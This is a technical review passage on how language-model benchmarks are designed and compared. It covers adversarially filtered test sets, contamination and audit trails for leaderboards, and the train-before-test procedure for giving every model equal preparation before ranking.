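Some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses might matter. A reader told that five kiwis were undersized could reasonably wonder whether to count them. Apple, where most of the team worked, did not release these problems. In a March 2026 rerun with newly generated clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 again lost accuracy on the full set. On the 117 of 945 problems whose clause an AI judge considered truly irrelevant, they lost at most two points, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, so better models can't fully explain the small loss.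 Ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original drop for the stronger models, although two AI judges often disagreed about which clauses were ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues observe a more basic limit, which is that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems because each version of a template has the same solution with different values. A model that has learned 100 solution methods could pass every version and fail on a problem that needs a new one.

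### Questions that a current model gets wrong

Designers can also build a test from questions that a current model gets wrong. For Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write inference questions and try them on a model as they went. A writer received a passage and a label, such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. If the model labelled it correctly, the writer tried again. If the model was wrong, other people checked the writer's label, and if it was right, the question could go into the test set. After each round, the team trained a stronger model and the writers started again.

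Accepting only questions that the current model gets wrong keeps out those it can answer with a shortcut. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues described in 2021, extended the method to question answering, sentiment and hate speech, with new rounds as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues mention it as a design that should resist saturation because its questions keep changing. The method needs a steady supply of writers and checkers, who need more attempts as models get better.

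The main objection is that such a test is hardest for the model used to build it. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of these questions are the same. If the designers keep only the first model's 200 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second 40%. If they keep the second model's errors instead, the scores are reversed.

ANLI's results fit this pattern. Writers tried to fool BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. The table shows how both kinds of model scored after training on SNLI and MultiNLI. Random guessing would score about 33%.

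| Model | SNLI (%) | ANLI round 1 (%) | ANLI round 2 (%) | ANLI round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary tests, but BERT scored higher on both rounds of test examples that people had written to fool RoBERTa. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl write that filtering removes tests of whatever the current model already does well. A later model could lose one of those abilities without any effect on its score.

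ImageNet-A applies the same idea to photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from the web, removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and kept 7,500 of the rest. Other networks of the time did almost as badly as the ResNet-50, with one scoring about 2%, so the pictures reveal weaknesses that many networks share.

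ImageNet-A did not stay difficult. When OpenAI introduced CLIP, it compared the model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and the ResNet 2.7%. This comparison exaggerates CLIP's advantage on natural distribution shifts, because ImageNet-A's designers had selected pictures that fooled a closely related model to the ResNet.

Dsouza and colleagues' automated method has a milder form of the same problem. It sets the difficulty for one target model, OpenAI's o4-mini in their experiments, and the same questions may be much easier or harder for another model. Designers could reduce this dependence on one model by filtering with several unrelated models, or by adding a random sample of unfiltered questions.

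### Reporting by difficulty, distance and changed rules

A designer can also learn more from existing questions by reporting several scores instead of one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose this for language models trained with reinforcement learning. They began by training models on a benchmark's test questions and comparing them with models trained on its ordinary training questions:

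gap = (accuracy after training on the test − accuracy after ordinary training) / accuracy after training on the test

With reinforcement learning, models trained on the test scored almost the same as models trained ordinarily. On GSM8K, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.9% after training on the test and 91.7% after ordinary training. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap ranged from about 5% to 36%. Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions of the same kind are no longer a demanding test. A small gap could also be a good sign, since a model that learns a general method from the training questions has little to gain from practising on the test. In either case, the score doesn't measure how well the method works on other kinds of questions.

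They therefore suggest three further tests.

Chen and colleagues trained five versions of a model, each on one difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Versions trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, yet all five had nearly the same average score across levels. Reporting a separate score for each level would show this difference with almost no extra work. The average sometimes shows it too. When the researchers selected each version by its best result on a balanced test, those trained on the hardest levels also had the highest averages.

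Researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each group less similar to the training data than the one before.

| Change in accuracy from training (points) | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

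This before-and-after comparison can reveal a loss of generality. The losses in the last column are only two or three problems out of 80, so they could be due to chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that training helps less as distance increases.

A counterfactual problem states a false rule and asks the model to follow it. For instance, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on counterfactual ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, the model ignored the new rule and used the normal order of operations. The main results do not include the models before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether that training caused the weakness. Reviewers also judged about 5% of a sample of the problems unsolvable under the stated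 rule.

### An audit trail for each leaderboard

All these designs can contain faulty questions, and readers of a leaderboard usually can't tell how many. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers and leaked questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, which would contain:

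- how people reviewed the questions, and what they removed;
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks do not state;
- what the organisers did to prevent leaks;
- how uncertain the scores are;
- a second score on the cleaner questions, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

SWE-bench Verified shows how much the second score could matter. OpenAI judged 82 of its 500 tasks faulty. The best model passed about 404 of the 500, so it solved between 77% of the other 418 tasks, if it passed all the faulty ones, and 97%, if it failed them all. Outsiders can't calculate the true figure because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI didn't say which tasks were faulty.

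Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that both companies kept promoting the scores. He wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them.

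Organisers can't easily publish a full audit trail for a hidden test, because examples of faulty questions reveal what the test contains. They could publish the number of faults and both scores while keeping the questions secret, but readers would then have to trust the count unless an outside auditor had access to the questions.

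## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Even a hidden test with no faulty questions can favour a model trained on that kind of question. Suppose two models are equally good at science, but one was trained on a million multiple-choice questions. That model will probably score higher on any new multiple-choice science test. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt compares models with unequal preparation to a worse student who prepared well for the exam and a better one who did not.

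This is training on the test task, and it is widespread. The developers of Qwen 1.5 put sample instructions and answers into the pretraining data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of theirs to look more like question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 settled their mix of sources partly by benchmark results. (BETR, which selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions, is a more systematic version of the same idea.)

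*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) treats such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because outsiders can't reliably detect it. The paper proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. It compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

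### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around the time that developers' reports began to mention these practices. Differences in computing power could distort the comparison, so they estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted

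A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is compute, r is the score from random guessing and ε is noise. Models with log C below the threshold c perform at chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Newer models led older ones by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. Some of the older models that caught up had started at the level of guessing.

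To test this explanation, the team reproduced the lead artificially by fine-tuning older models on the practice data. The fine-tuned models beat untouched copies of themselves by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on practice data removed the difference.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. In a multiple-choice format, the model is given all the options and picks a letter. In a cloze format, it isn't given the list, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. On ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, newer models scored about 7 to 12 points higher than older ones with multiple choice, but the two groups differed by at most 1.2 points with cloze. Memorised questions probably don't explain the multiple-choice gap, because memorisation should help in both formats. An ordinary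 MMLU score therefore depends on both knowledge and skill at multiple-choice tests.

Restricting access to the questions, or writing new ones, did not remove newer models' advantage. The organisers of one leaderboard had chosen GPQA because access to its questions is restricted, and MuSR because it was too recent to be in most training data. Newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR. Scores on these tests are close together, so relative to the gap between the best and worst models, these leads were nearly as large as the lead on MMLU. After fine-tuning, they shrank to 0.2 points or less.

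The adjustment worked less well on two other tests, where the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the lead was no longer statistically significant. The remaining lead on MATH could come from a real improvement or from another mismatch between practice and test.

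Newer models can still be better. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute, but it takes far less compute to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

Besides making the older models familiar with the test, fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach them mathematics that the newer models had learned in pretraining. In that case, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real difference in ability, although one that took little training to close. Test familiarity alone is a more plausible explanation for their lead on MMLU, where changing the format was enough to remove it.

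### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones improve quickly beyond some size. Performance on MMLU is a standard example. Among the older models, accuracy began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² pretraining operations, roughly what the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model used.

After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold on MMLU was about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, some 23 times lower than before and close to the compute used to train the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy also became easier to predict from compute. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% after. The results on GSM8K were similar, though the line fitted less well.

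The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which takes the model's probabilities into account. The metric therefore can't be the whole explanation here, although some earlier work attributed emergence to it because accuracy doesn't measure progress towards the right answer. Much of the apparent jump seems to come from small models' trouble with the multiple-choice format. Practice moved the threshold to much smaller models but did not eliminate it.

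### The train-before-test procedure

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general way of comparing models:

1. Choose a benchmark that has its own training data, with at least 1,000 examples.
2. Set aside some data for validation, separate from the test questions.
3. Fine-tune every model on the same training examples, for five passes at each of three learning rates.
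4. For each model, keep the version that does best on the validation data.
5. Run that version on the test questions and rank the models.

They applied this to 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters. They compared the rankings with those from direct evaluation, which tests each model without this fine-tuning.

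They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. Four models make six pairs. Four of the pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks, and two (B and C, B and D) are reversed. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) / all pairs = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

The average tau over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after equal preparation, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, a typical pair of benchmarks ranked about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the preparation and about 12% after.

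Benchmarks on the same subject did not agree especially well under direct evaluation. Giving every model the same preparation raised tau between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.55 to 0.84. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions for which the model must write an answer. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Preparing models with five solved examples in the prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning, and it raised the average tau to 0.61. Chance errors in the scores explain little of the original disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, the average tau was 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after.

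They also applied principal component analysis to the full table of scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That combination explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement, for example if some models learn faster from any training set. To check, Zhang and colleagues used documents written after the models' release to measure perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (an average tau of 0.78), so the benchmark rankings reflect something already present in the base models. The agreement was weaker for models trained to follow instructions (a tau of 0.51).

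### Models of similar size

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger than another can be expected to score higher on most tests. Benchmark results agreed much less among models of similar size, which are the ones people usually compare when choosing a model.

| Parameters (billions) | Average tau, direct evaluation | Average tau, same preparation |
|---|---|---|
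| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal preparation helped in every group. But a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Zhang and colleagues expected agreement to drop, because the main component of the scores rises with pretraining compute and models of one size differ less in compute. Models of similar ability are also more likely to be ranked in the wrong order by chance. Even so, someone choosing between two 7-billion-parameter models should not assume that the one that scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on another.

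### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training data, and the choice of substitute affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of worked problems. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

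Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model attempts that question repeatedly and earns a reward for correct answers, which teaches it the format. In the second stage, it works on the test questions without the official answers. It produces 32 answers to each question and earns a reward for those that match the most common one, which the method treats as correct.

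The second stage trains every model in the same way on the test questions, without the official answers. This still resembles the contamination that benchmark designers try to prevent. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The models scored nearly the same on the two halves.

Like ordinary fine-tuning, the method made model rankings more consistent, raising the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. On GSM8K with a very small model, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning.

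Wang and Heckel then used it to examine models that other teams had trained to reason better. In published results, several such versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher than the original on average, but equal preparation removed nearly all of that lead. On MATH500, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.6%, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After equal preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

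The "before" scores came from the models' own papers, so different test settings may explain part of the change. The specialised Llama model scored lower after preparation than its own paper reported. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning, but this interpretation is open to the same question as the GSM8K result. Their preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced some of the specialised models. The experiment shows that a short run of this training gives the original model most of the same benefit, whether that benefit is familiarity or better reasoning.

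Equal preparation doesn't erase all differences between models that started from the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the worked answers of a much stronger model, kept its lead after every model had received the same preparation.

On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, preparation raised the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. However, majority voting can reward a model for repeating the same wrong answer. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for one model, it answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and earned the reward for agreement, though only 25% of its answers were correct. The method is also unsuitable for writing programs, because agreement between sampled programs is not a reliable sign that they work.

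### Limits of equal preparation

All 61 models in the train-before-test study date from before 2025, and today's leading systems are far larger. Only two of the 24 benchmarks, GSM8K and NQ-Open, require a written answer, and most of the others are multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also dropped five benchmarks because fine-tuning did not help more than a fifth of the models, which probably makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is.

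Fine-tuning a model requires its weights or a fine-tuning service from its developer. Some commercial developers do not readily offer either, so outsiders can't easily apply the method to the models whose rankings attract the most attention. The method also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time for fine-tuning and 400 for testing. Giving every model the same preparation also doesn't remove leaked answers, since a model that has memorised test questions will probably retain them after fine-tuning.

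The procedure also measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which is how well a model can do after adaptation. This is the right measure for a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents. The direct score is more relevant to someone who will use the model as released. For that person, MedGemma-3-4B gets 69.4% of the diagnoses right, and practising the test format is a real improvement if the work has the same format.

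### Agreement between benchmarks and general ability

A factor that explains 86% of the variation across 24 benchmarks could be interpreted as general ability. Similar factors appear without fine-tuning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models in which the average correlation between twelve tests was 0.73. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago.

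However, the common factor among language models could reflect differences in size and compute. If children aged four to sixteen took a reading test and ran a race, the two rankings would agree quite well because older children do better at both, but that would not show that reading and running are one ability. In the study of 591 models, the common factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters. The lower agreement among models of similar size also fits this explanation. The perplexity result does not show which explanation is right, because perplexity also improves with compute.

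*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a standard test from psychology. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on a geography test (discriminant validity). If all benchmarks correlate equally, their scores may reflect only a general skill at benchmarks.

After equal preparation, there is little evidence that the tests measure distinct abilities. The language-understanding tests correlated about as strongly with the question-answering tests (average tau 0.76) as with one another (0.75). Mathematics stands out more, with a tau of 0.84 between its tests and 0.66 to 0.77 with the other groups, but it has only two tests. Programming may be more distinct. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, although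 some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

None of the 24 benchmarks requires a model to write a program or hold a conversation. Their agreement is good evidence that a model that leads on several of them after equal preparation will do well on another short test of the same sort, but much weaker evidence that it will write better programs.
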